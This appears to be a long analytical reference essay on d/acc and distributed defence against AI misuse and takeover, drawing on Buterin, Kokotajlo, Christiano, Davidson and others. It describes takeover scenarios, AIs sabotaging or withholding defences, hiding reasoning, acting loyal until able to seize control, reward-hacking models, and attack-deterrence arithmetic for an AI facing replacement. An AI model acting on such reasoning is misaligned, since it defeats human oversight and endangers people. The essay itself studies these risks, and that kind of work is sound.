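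A balance of power does not prevent this and may make it worse. A single secure ruler could keep people in charge of slower institutions, but competitors who did so would fall behind. Buterin made a similar point in 2023, writing that in any competitive universe, civilisations where humans give up control would outperform those where they insist on keeping it. He compared a person commanding a superintelligence to an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult. The adult could probably talk the child into signing a release. He feared that even a stable balance of friendly AIs would leave people as pets, as he thought they were in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent Minds make all the important decisions.

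Dividing AI into many limited services, as Drexler recommends, may not help either. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) relays a worry that such services will be better at measurable goals, such as profit or clicks, than at vague ones, such as giving readers something of real value. AI could then strengthen some of society's worst tendencies without empowering ordinary people to match.

One reply is that people could live well without wages if everybody held shares in the companies that AI ran. Retired people lend this some support, since in many democracies they do little paid work but have good pensions and considerable political influence. But they are safer than everyone else would be, because the workers who pay for pensions expect to need them too. Most people also own few shares, and the state that protected their property would have less need of them.

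Another reply is that loyal AIs would warn people in time. They might well, but a company director who gets the warning still has to choose between delegating decisions and losing to a rival who delegates. Competitors would need a common rule, such as a requirement that people make certain decisions. AI could help them negotiate the rule and check that everyone follows it.

Drexler would have people choose the plans while AI did the other work faster. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) concludes from his work that good outcomes depend on the institutions that direct AI. This seems right, but the institutions would have to give people a real choice. If the AI advisers are nearly always right, a minister who overrules them will usually look foolish, and the minister's approval may become a formality even if the law still requires it.

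### Merging with AI

Buterin's answer was to make people more capable, so that they would not have to command AI far more capable than they are. He wanted to begin with tools that keep a person involved throughout, such as a drawing program in which the artist and the AI revise a picture together. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting the communication delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically or run their minds on computers. He hoped that human feedback at every step would leave less reason to give the AI control of the overall plan.

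The proposal gives developers something useful to build now, but the speed of the human brain limits how far it can go. Buterin imagined an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. If the human part of a merged mind does a share h of the thinking at its old speed, and the parts work in turn, the whole is faster than an unaided person by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/1000)

If the brain does 10% of the thinking, the merged mind is about 10 times as fast as a person. If it does 1%, the merged mind is about 91 times as fast, which is still less than a tenth of the AI's speed. A quicker connection does not help, because the formula already assumes that messages between the parts take no time. A person could concentrate on the few decisions that matter most, but people who left even those decisions to the machine would be faster. Competition would therefore push people to do less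 of the thinking themselves, just as it pushes companies to replace their managers.

The technology also has a long way to go. In 2023, two research teams reported implants that turned a paralysed person's attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of ordinary conversation. The implants restored part of a lost ability rather than adding a new one. In 2024, scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone is not a working mind. Research done by AI might shorten the wait, but people would then need very powerful AI before they had the protection Buterin wants against it.

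Buterin acknowledged that the changes might be irreversible, that powerful people might get them first, and that a device that could read and write thoughts would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He wanted a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work, so that no company controlled it. Open development might prevent hidden features, but people would still have to pay for surgery. If only the rich could afford to merge, the result could resemble the lords and castles that Buterin wants d/acc to avoid.

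Running minds on computers would also bring back the problem of copies, because whoever owned enough computers could run a thousand copies of one person, all with the same goals and blind spots. The copies would have even more reason to trust each other than OpenAI's agents had, and a rival who wanted to keep up might have to run copies too.

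## Where the precedent fails for superintelligence

In the historical cases behind the five conditions, nobody had to defend against something much cleverer than themselves. The smallpox virus could not plan, and the officials who lied about Sverdlovsk were no smarter than the pathologists who hid evidence from them. Superintelligence would change that, but how much the change matters depends on how far ahead of the defenders the AI is.

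People may attack each other with AI that does what its user asks. An AI may also pursue its own goals. If it has only a *modest lead*, other AI systems can still find and block most of what it tries, but with an *overwhelming lead* it could defeat all of them together. People who disagree about whether defence can work often have different situations in mind, such as a criminal with a chatbot and an AI that already runs the army.

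### The takeover in AI 2027

In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the fictional American company OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has made its AI loyal. The AI wins the trust of the company's leaders and the US government, then makes a deal with DeepCent's AI, which isn't loyal to people either. Their joint successor, Consensus-1, covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels until people are in its way. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen diseases that spread quietly and, once almost everyone has caught them, triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors, such as sailors on submarines.

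In his July 2025 reply, Buterin set aside the scenario's dates, though he expects superhuman AI later than 2027. He objected that the scenario has everyone else's defences stand still, even though people in it can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He found it implausible that they would not also have a wearable device that makes and injects a treatment for any new infection. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and lamps in buildings.

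He didn't claim that people would win such a war. He thought a high chance that the attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. This deterrence requires survivors who can retaliate and an AI that has something to lose, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI values total control at 100 and its present position at 60. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%. But if the survivors are too weak to retaliate, and the AI would still keep a position worth 50, attacking is worthwhile at any chance above 20%. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might value its present position at only 10. It would then gain by attacking at any chance above 10%, even if failure left it with nothing.

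Buterin gave three preconditions for his defences to protect more than a few hobbyists:

1. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security, including defences against germs and drones.
2. The leading AI must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once.
3. It must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to work on defence.

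He thought the first could go either way. Governments might all depend on one supplier, such as the American software company Palantir, or they might choose tools that are open and locally developed. His hopes for the other two rest on falling bug rates and personal AI assistants. All three have to hold at the same time. If each independently had a 70% chance, the chance of all three would be 34%. They probably aren't independent, because an AI that could persuade almost anyone could also get itself put in charge of the police.

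### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. He accepted that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right, and that building one dominant AI is not the only path forward. He also thought real events would probably be messier than his scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words.

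The most serious objection in the discussion came from Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that AI would make all the filters, sensors and secure software in the scenario, and that the best AIs are allied with each other. If a defence would block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo imagined that by 2028 the leading companies would have bought, absorbed or crushed their competitors, leaving no independent developer. OpenBrain could still fund plenty of impressive d/acc projects, "except for the ones that would actually work".

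Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover at Forethought, thought people might notice if an AI withheld good ideas for defence. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the staff could train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would stop OpenAI from amassing unaccountable power, and OpenAI would probably be carrying out none of them. Yet this doesn't cause enough alarm to change anything, because people cannot tell malice from an ordinary difference of opinion.

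Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, replied that OpenAI would change if the government and most of society pressed it to, and that a company has at least that much power over its own AI. Kokotajlo agreed for a company whose staff all distrusted their AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and worried about China instead. So the dispute is largely about whether the people in charge would become suspicious in time. Davidson's test also gets weaker as the lead grows, because it can only reveal missing ideas that human experts could have had.

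Buterin's argument therefore needs at least one capable AI that is independent of the attacker. Kokotajlo granted that a friendly rival could foil any particular attack with careful preparation. Having many companies may not be enough to produce an independent AI because, as Demski noted, they would all train their AIs on similar data with similar methods.

### Only one try

People can learn from an air crash because most people were not on the plane. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI's dangers for more than twenty years, has long argued that superintelligence gives people a single chance, since the first serious failure may leave nobody to learn from it. *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)*, a November 2026 post republished by LessWrong.ru (2026), describes three dangers that are worse in combination: a superintelligent model could kill or impoverish billions of people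 quickly, it could be very different from earlier models, and people could not easily alter it once it was in wide use. People would have time to respond if the harm were slow, and earlier tests would be some guide to the new model if it resembled the old ones.

Testing doesn't solve this. If an AI behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, its developer can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 similar situations. But no developer can safely stage the situation that matters, in which the AI could seize control and keep it. A disloyal AI that understands its position has good reason to act loyal until it gets that chance.

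The best reply is that weaker AIs will fail first and people will learn from them, as they have from the attack on Hugging Face. Some disloyal AIs will also have reason not to wait, because developers replace their models every few months. An AI that expects to be replaced may act even if it will probably fail, and its attempt would warn everyone.

A warning helps only if people fix the fault. Christiano and Wiblin report that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano fears that people might struggle to recover if a much later model, such as a GPT-10, caused an incident like the one at Hugging Face. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects many people to doubt that such an incident could snowball. He lists several ways it might end better, including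 the AI getting its reward and losing interest in further control, or people noticing before the damage was irreversible.

When people misuse AI, the single-chance argument applies mainly to engineered plagues, because societies survive most other attacks and can learn from them. If an AI has a modest lead, the reply about early failures is probably stronger than the single-chance argument, though a world with several such AIs would repeatedly run the risk that one succeeds. If the lead is overwhelming, the single-chance argument is clearly stronger.

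### Noticing that something is wrong

METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because the agents wrote down their reasoning and seldom tried to hide it from people. A more capable AI might not write its reasoning down, or might hide it. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said in the last of his lectures that AI systems can already recognise when people are testing them, and that they adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants.

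Concealment is hard to keep up, though. An AI that held a million conversations a day and gave itself away in one out of ten million would do so every ten days on average. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, mentioned that plotting AIs also need a way to check that the successors they build share their goals, and have to keep people from discovering that method and using it themselves. He thought superintelligent AIs could probably manage this, but that it might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat better than people.

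The larger problem may be getting anyone to act on the evidence. Indian newspapers could publish famine photographs that everyone understood, but one odd conversation with an AI in ten million looks like a glitch. Much of the evidence is also inside companies that lose money if they stop. An AI with a modest lead would probably leave traces that a determined outsider with access could find, but if its lead were overwhelming, people could not count on seeing anything until it no longer needed to hide.

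### The speed of repair

*AI 2027* imagines AIs that think 2,400 times as fast as people. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious vulnerability found by Anthropic, and in that time such an AI would do 92 years' worth of human thinking. If defenders have similar AI, thinking speed gives neither side an advantage, and the result depends on work that nobody can speed up much, such as growing a virus or fitting a filter. That work usually favours the attacker, because causing one outbreak takes far less of it than protecting every building.

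Before he had read Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky questioned the hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid had not led to massive investment in fast preventive defences. His examples count against assuming that somebody will build such defences in time, though they don't show that the defences are impossible. The best counterexample came later, when Anthropic let defenders use Mythos Preview first, but the long queue of unpatched flaws supports Yudkowsky's point.

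Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how much a lead of a few months matters. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind would lose, because the leader might find a strategy they had not thought of. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the best AI. But at least one of them would also have to make its AI trustworthy, and he expected doing so to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month gap was fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure or taking over the world would take years.

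Their estimates are easier to compare at a fixed pace of progress. Christiano thinks ten years of AI progress could happen in one. At that pace, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old rate, and the roughly four-month lag of open-weight models behind closed ones equals more than three. If progress is only twice as fast, a six-month lead equals one year. Davidson is probably right if the leader still has to spend years building factories, and Kokotajlo is probably right if the leader can win with software, persuasion or a pathogen.

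### Being overpowered

Christiano gave his Hinton Lectures, a yearly series on AI safety, in Toronto in November 2026. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He expects AI to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. The recent pace of progress suggests to him that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

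He also argues that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the AI could confuse the public about whether the trouble came from the AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company. This makes Buterin's third precondition harder to meet, because the AI would only have to make people disagree about whom they were defending against, rather than convince everyone that defence was pointless. Anyone who switched their AI off would also fall behind rivals who kept theirs running.

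Kokotajlo agreed that Buterin's preconditions might prevent a single knockout blow, but he did not think they would decide a war. Even if France's power grid withstood the hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the combined factories of the United States and China. Finnveden likewise doubted that local police forces with their own AI could match a national army. He suggested that a government could buy military AI from several companies and use different systems to run different units, though this would fail if all the systems sided with one another.

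Davidson thought people might be better able than other AIs to make a deal with an AI that informs on the others, because courts enforce people's contracts, while an AI that plans to break the law struggles to make believable promises. Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted that people would credibly promise a large enough share of the world's resources. He added that once AIs passed some level of ability, people could not judge which one was telling the truth about the others.

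When people misuse AI, this condition holds as long as no government or company has AI far better than everybody else's. Buterin considers people close to the military the main source of risk. A general with an obedient AI and an overwhelming lead could overpower the rest of the world, just as a disloyal AI could. Others can resist someone with a modest lead if they act together, but an overwhelming lead breaks the condition by definition, so people have to prevent it.

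### Threats that nobody can picture

Demski thought it was a mistake to check *AI 2027*'s weapons one by one, because a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any people can foresee. Another commenter, Viliam, imagined an AI that designed a virus together with a filter that stopped every virus except that one. If only the attacker understands a weapon, defenders cannot show people what to look for, as health workers did when they showed villagers a picture of smallpox.

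People do not always need to understand an attack to defend against it, however. General defences such as air filters and memory-safe languages limit the attacker's choices, although they cannot cover a type of attack that nobody has thought of. People could also ask a slightly weaker AI to explain the danger, but they would again have to judge whether that AI is honest.

Thane Ruthenis, another participant, argued that even mathematical proof would not settle it, because any tool a superintelligent AI gave people to verify its promises would exploit a bug in the software that checks proofs or a predictable mistake in human reasoning. Shapira, in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, links to a report of such a bug in the core of Lean, a widely used proof checker, that let it accept a proof of a false statement. People can repair a bug like this once it is reported, and several independently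 written checkers would be harder to fool. That should be enough against an AI with a modest lead, but nobody can say how many checkers would be enough against one far cleverer than the people who wrote them.

### How far the precedent reaches

The table gives this reference's own judgement of how well each condition holds.

| Condition | People misuse AI | An AI has a modest lead | An AI has an overwhelming lead |
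|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are survivable | Usually, except for some plagues | Probably | No |
| Failures are visible | Mostly | In part, with access to records | Only when it is too late |
| Repairs outpace harm | Sometimes in software, rarely in biology | Only with independent AI and early preparation | No |
| Nobody can overpower the rest | Yes, if several parties have similar AI | Yes, if the others act together | No |
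| Defenders understand the threat | Yes, often with AI's help | Often, if some AI is honest | Probably not |

The history of open systems is a good guide to human misuse, including the problems with relying on volunteers and slow updates. When one AI is modestly ahead, that history is a useful guide only if dispersed defenders have AI that the leader does not control. It gives almost no reason to expect distributed defence to beat an AI with an overwhelming lead.

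Whether a lead is modest or overwhelming also depends on everyone else's defences, though. Buterin argued that people can change how easily the leading AI could eliminate everyone else. An AI six months ahead might easily defeat a world with insecure software and poorly ventilated buildings, but fail against one that had spent ten years improving its defences. This is his strongest answer to Kokotajlo, who agreed that more time would leave more room for defensive technology, but it requires people to do most of the work before the lead appears.

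Kokotajlo would still not rely on protecting potential victims. He pointed out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour. He would tolerate some disloyal AIs if they were weak, but he thinks the most powerful AIs must be trustworthy at every stage.

### How large a lead to expect

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and reject the idea of an AI racing ahead of everyone else. They say a new method takes years to become a useful product, and organisations take longer still to reorganise around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power. People became powerful mainly through their tools, and they can use AI as another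 tool without handing over control. An AI would get authority over something important only after proving reliable in less important work, and its owners could limit its permissions and monitor it.

*AI as Normal Technology* shares Buterin's view that society should become more resilient and avoid confining AI to a few hands, but its case depends on slow adoption. In November 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, and several *AI 2027* contributors published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

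In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He argued that people might be unable to compete with or control an AI even if it were trained entirely inside a data centre. If so, its power would not depend on hospitals and factories adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that many skills require practice in the real world, where feedback is slow.

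Christiano's estimates are not very stable. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By mid-November he had told Patel that the chance of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. In his lectures, he compared the odds to a coin flip if developers built AI as fast as they could. He said he had no quantitative model and that any such figure was a subjective opinion.

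He gave reasons for the change. In a year, AI had gone from completing fewer than 2% of a set of freelance jobs, each about ten hours long, to an acceptable standard to completing about 40%. He thought AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. According to Shapira, METR also judged that research at Anthropic was moving at about twice its earlier rate, with roughly 80% of that progress due to AI.

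These results count against any forecast that AI will improve slowly. They are weaker evidence about how quickly it will gain power outside the laboratory. Outsiders cannot check the private data METR used, and a doubling at one company is far from ten years of progress in one year. A faster pace for everyone also does not necessarily put one developer far ahead. If the leading companies all speed up together and stay within a few months of each other, there may still be several strong AIs, though each month of lead would matter more.

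## What distributed defence still needs from central authority

Better defences take years to build, and superintelligence may arrive before they are ready. In January 2025 Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that there would be time to build everything he wanted if strong AI were half a century away. But if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, governments would also have to slow the dangerous work, even if this upset powerful people. Buterin admitted that he had offered only "vague appeals" on this point, and asked himself what regulation he would support if superintelligence might be five years away.

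Buterin saw two common faults in AI regulation. The first is that rules can go out of date quickly. California's SB-1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million, so a rule based on cost was already going out of date. The second is that governments tend to exempt their own armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe. He proposed legal liability, which doesn't depend on how developers build a model, and a way to switch off most of the world's AI chips, including military ones.

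### Who should pay for the damage

Buterin would start by making the people and companies that use AI liable for the damage it causes, because they decide what it does. Liable users would want AI that follows their instructions closely, and would avoid systems that act on their own. Developers would have no new reason to keep their models secret or check customers' identities. But many users could not pay for a catastrophe, and some would be anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer has enough money to be worth suing, so developers would still have to offer products that customers could trust. User liability may work for ordinary damage, but it would hardly deter a terrorist who doesn't expect to survive.

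Making deployers liable would give the companies that run models for others a reason to screen requests and close suspicious accounts. It would do nothing to stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computers. Buterin thought this was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. That is less reassuring now that open models develop dangerous hacking capabilities only a few months after closed ones.

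Developers can do the most to make a model safe, and they usually have money to pay for harm it causes. But if they were liable for whatever strangers did with their weights, many would stop publishing them. Buterin suggests a kind of tax on control. A company would be free to build something it doesn't control, but if it kept control, it would have to use perhaps 20% of that control for purposes the law sets. This would protect open-source developers, but it would also let a company with a dangerous model escape much of its responsibility by publishing the weights.

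Buterin's most unusual idea is to make people liable for equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. Under this rule, if OpenAI's agents had gone on to use Hugging Face's computers to shut down a hospital, its patients could have sued Hugging Face as well as OpenAI. Owners would then pay for some of the harm that their poor security does to others, which the careless members in Varian's models ignore. The rule would also punish victims. A small clinic can't tell whether its software has an undiscovered flaw, and a power plant may have to wait months to install a patch. Insurers could help by charging less to customers who update quickly, as long as the courts excused owners who had taken reasonable care.

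Liability works badly for the largest disasters, whoever bears it. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to buy a $5 billion safeguard that would remove the risk. Liability also can't be enforced if the disaster destroys the courts.

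Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Amodei's plans, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### A switch for the world's AI chips

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

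Manufacturers would put a small, secure component in every industrial AI chip. Three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, would each publish a digital signature every week. The component would let the chip run for another week only if it received all three signatures. If one body refused to sign, every such chip in the world would stop within days.

The signatures would be the same for every chip, so nobody could renew one customer's chips without renewing everyone's. Buterin would also consider requiring proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would make it hard to give them secretly to a favoured user. He intends this all-or-nothing design to prevent the military exemptions that a law could include. The scheme would not cover phones and home computers, and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending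 it to them.

Chips that people have already bought would have no lock either. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the lock, the old chips' share of the total after n years is

1/2ⁿ

ignoring those that wear out. It takes about 3.3 years before the switch can stop 90% of computing power, and 6.6 years before it can stop 99%. If computing power doubles every six months, these times halve. So the scheme suits someone who expects trouble in five or ten years, but it would barely be working in time for the three-year forecast that prompted it.

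Who owns the unlocked chips also matters. If an army has 3% of the world's computing power, all on chips without locks, and the switch stops 95% of the total, the army will have 60% of what is still running. A government could arrange this by ordering special chips for its own use, which would restore the military exemption that Buterin wanted to avoid. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check the factories as well as the data centres.

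A hostile group could also take control of the signing bodies. Suppose it has an independent 5% chance per year of capturing each one. The table compares Buterin's rule with one that needs only two of the three signatures.

| Signatures needed | Yearly chance that the group could stop chips without good reason | Yearly chance that it could keep them running in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 14% | 0.01% |
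| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Buterin's rule makes a pause fairly easy to cause and very hard to prevent. That is sensible if a false alarm would mean a few bad weeks but missing a real danger could end civilisation. Groups also have limited reason to cause a false alarm, because stopping their rivals' chips would normally stop their own, unless they had a stock of unlocked chips. However, an AI that could steal all three secret signing keys could keep the chips running even if the signing bodies wanted to stop them.

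A pause would also stop AI that defenders use. Mozilla would lose much of the AI help it uses to find software flaws, and laboratories would lose AI tools for designing vaccines. Buterin thinks people would gain more than they lost, because a tenfold or hundredfold cut in computing power might decide a fast battle with a runaway AI. But as hospitals and power companies come to rely on AI, the signers will find it harder to withhold their signatures.

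One critic called the idea naive without military enforcement, which he did not expect. Coinlive reported that Buterin agreed the task was daunting but thought it easier than other kinds of pause, because hardware would enforce it and people would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on data centres, and Buterin again said he would rather build a pause button than slow AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*. The hardware timetable makes these two options less different, because a pause button requires years of costly preparation while nothing appears to be wrong.

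### Watching everyone or trusting someone

Bostrom made the most systematic case for strong central authority in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For instance, physicists might have discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. Luckily, a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make.

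Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and they can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom concludes that general protection would require effective global governance and extremely effective policing, for which he imagines a surveillance device called the "freedom tag". He recognises that despots could use the same surveillance to entrench their rule.

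d/acc tries to turn black balls grey by making attacks fail. This is plausible for many computer viruses and some biological ones, but no filter would save a city from a home-made nuclear bomb. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on whether such a technology exists, which nobody knows. If it does, the earlier arithmetic for a thousand independent actors applies, and even a defence that stops 99% of attempts may not be enough.

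The chip switch is a milder form of central control because inspectors would watch equipment rather than people. Dangerous AI currently needs big data centres, just as a bomb needs an enrichment plant. But Buterin expects that anything a supercomputer can do will probably be possible on a laptop about five years later. Controlling laptops would take something much closer to the freedom tag. The switch can therefore only postpone Bostrom's dilemma, and people would need good defences by the time it stopped working.

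The opposite danger is that whoever controls the strongest AI uses it to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that a coup has always needed many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders. AI could replace both. They describe three ways this might happen:

- A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
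- Somebody could secretly train a model to serve him, then let the army or government adopt it without knowing.
- A small group could keep the best AI for planning, hacking or weapons design to itself.

Buterin had a similar fear in 2023, when OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees. He worried that the same kind of technology would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, oppress an entire country.

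Licensing a few developers, or merging them into one national project, makes all three routes easier. Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI that helps with coups, let independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several bodies that can restrain each other. They don't conclude that everyone should have every model. Most of their proposals require a state with working courts and a legislature that can demand answers, because spreading out the technology is not enough if one person commands the institutions that use it.

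In Buterin's nine polls, most people preferred a delay to a monopoly, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. He therefore wondered whether it might be more popular to ban extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with exceptions for medicine, and require developers to publish the models that remained legal. This would reduce the profit from racing and give everyone equal access. But Buterin asked people to assume that somebody had to restrict the technology, so the results don't show how many would have preferred no restriction. He also didn't ask who would enforce the delay. A ten-year ban needs inspectors and penalties, and people who distrust a single AI project may also distrust a body with the power to shut projects down.

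### Paying for defences that everyone can use

Central authorities can also raise money, which d/acc badly needs because people can benefit from an open design without paying for it. Suppose each dollar spent designing a cheap air monitor benefits 100 people by 2 cents each. The group gets $2 of benefit, but someone who donates a dollar alone loses 98 cents, so nobody donates.

Governments can solve this with taxes, but then officials choose the projects. Buterin helped to develop an alternative called *quadratic funding*, in which a sponsor adds to people's donations. If the donors give c₁, c₂, … cₙ, the project receives

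(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the project gets only that $100, so the rule rewards broad support. Because of the square roots, when 100 people give equal amounts, each extra dollar from one of them raises the total by about $100. In the example above, that $100 brings the donor $2 of benefit, which makes giving the dollar worthwhile. The sponsor's money in effect makes each donor count everyone's benefit as well as their own.

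In practice the sponsor's money runs out, so organisers scale the payments down. The scheme also rewards fraud, since a person who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts gets the same $10,000 as 100 real supporters giving $1 each. Organisers need a way to check that donors are different people, preferably without revealing who they are. Donors also mostly support projects they have heard of. Buterin complains that apps get the money while the obscure component they all depend on, "maintained by a guy in Nebraska", gets nothing.

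His newer scheme, *deep funding*, is meant to find that component. He cites a study in which people would pay about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. People are bad at such large questions, so deep funding asks jurors smaller ones, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. Each juror answers a few randomly chosen questions. Anyone may submit an AI model that answers all the remaining questions, and the organisers combine the models in whatever way best matches the jurors' answers.

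Suppose the combined answers give a database's components half the credit for its success, and give the compression tool xz a tenth of that half. If a sponsor puts $1 million into the database, xz gets $50,000, which would have paid for some help for its tired volunteer. The scheme suits neglected software that others already use, but works much less well for a vaccine against a disease that hasn't appeared, because nothing depends on it yet. Neither scheme creates money, so somebody still has to provide it.

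The funds for defensive work are small. Balvi, which funds open-source work on airborne disease, began in 2021 with a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI, and they planned to spend far more in 2026. The table compares the 2025 spending with three of the better-known funding commitments to defence.

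| Commitment | Amount | Share of $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Buterin's money for secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, as iProUP reported | $40 million | 0.01% |
| Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £300 million (about $400 million) | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's credits for defenders | $1 billion | 0.25% |

The list is incomplete, and the last item is credit for OpenAI's own services, so it costs the company less than $1 billion in cash. The research firm Gartner estimated worldwide spending on information security at about $213 billion in 2025. Most of that pays for organisations to protect themselves, which fits Bono's argument that companies spend too little on shared defences. Buterin thought $5 billion would cover early detection, air filtering and similar measures, which is about what those four technology companies spent every five days.

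### Slowing down together

In 2026 people inside the leading AI companies began asking for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). No company wanted to slow down alone, since its rivals would overtake it.

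Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. By 2026 AI was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. An extra year or two, he thought, could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. He proposed three steps:

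1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify it.

Even the second step needs a government. Rival companies that agree to release better products more slowly may break competition laws, which stop sellers from colluding against customers. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was written for lawyers who face this problem. The political problem was worse. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that President Trump rejected the slowdown, while China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China some grounds for suspicion by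 also wanting to keep restricting its access to advanced chips. Buterin, who would rather limit everyone equally, had already criticised plans in which one side races ahead and then imposes limits on the other.

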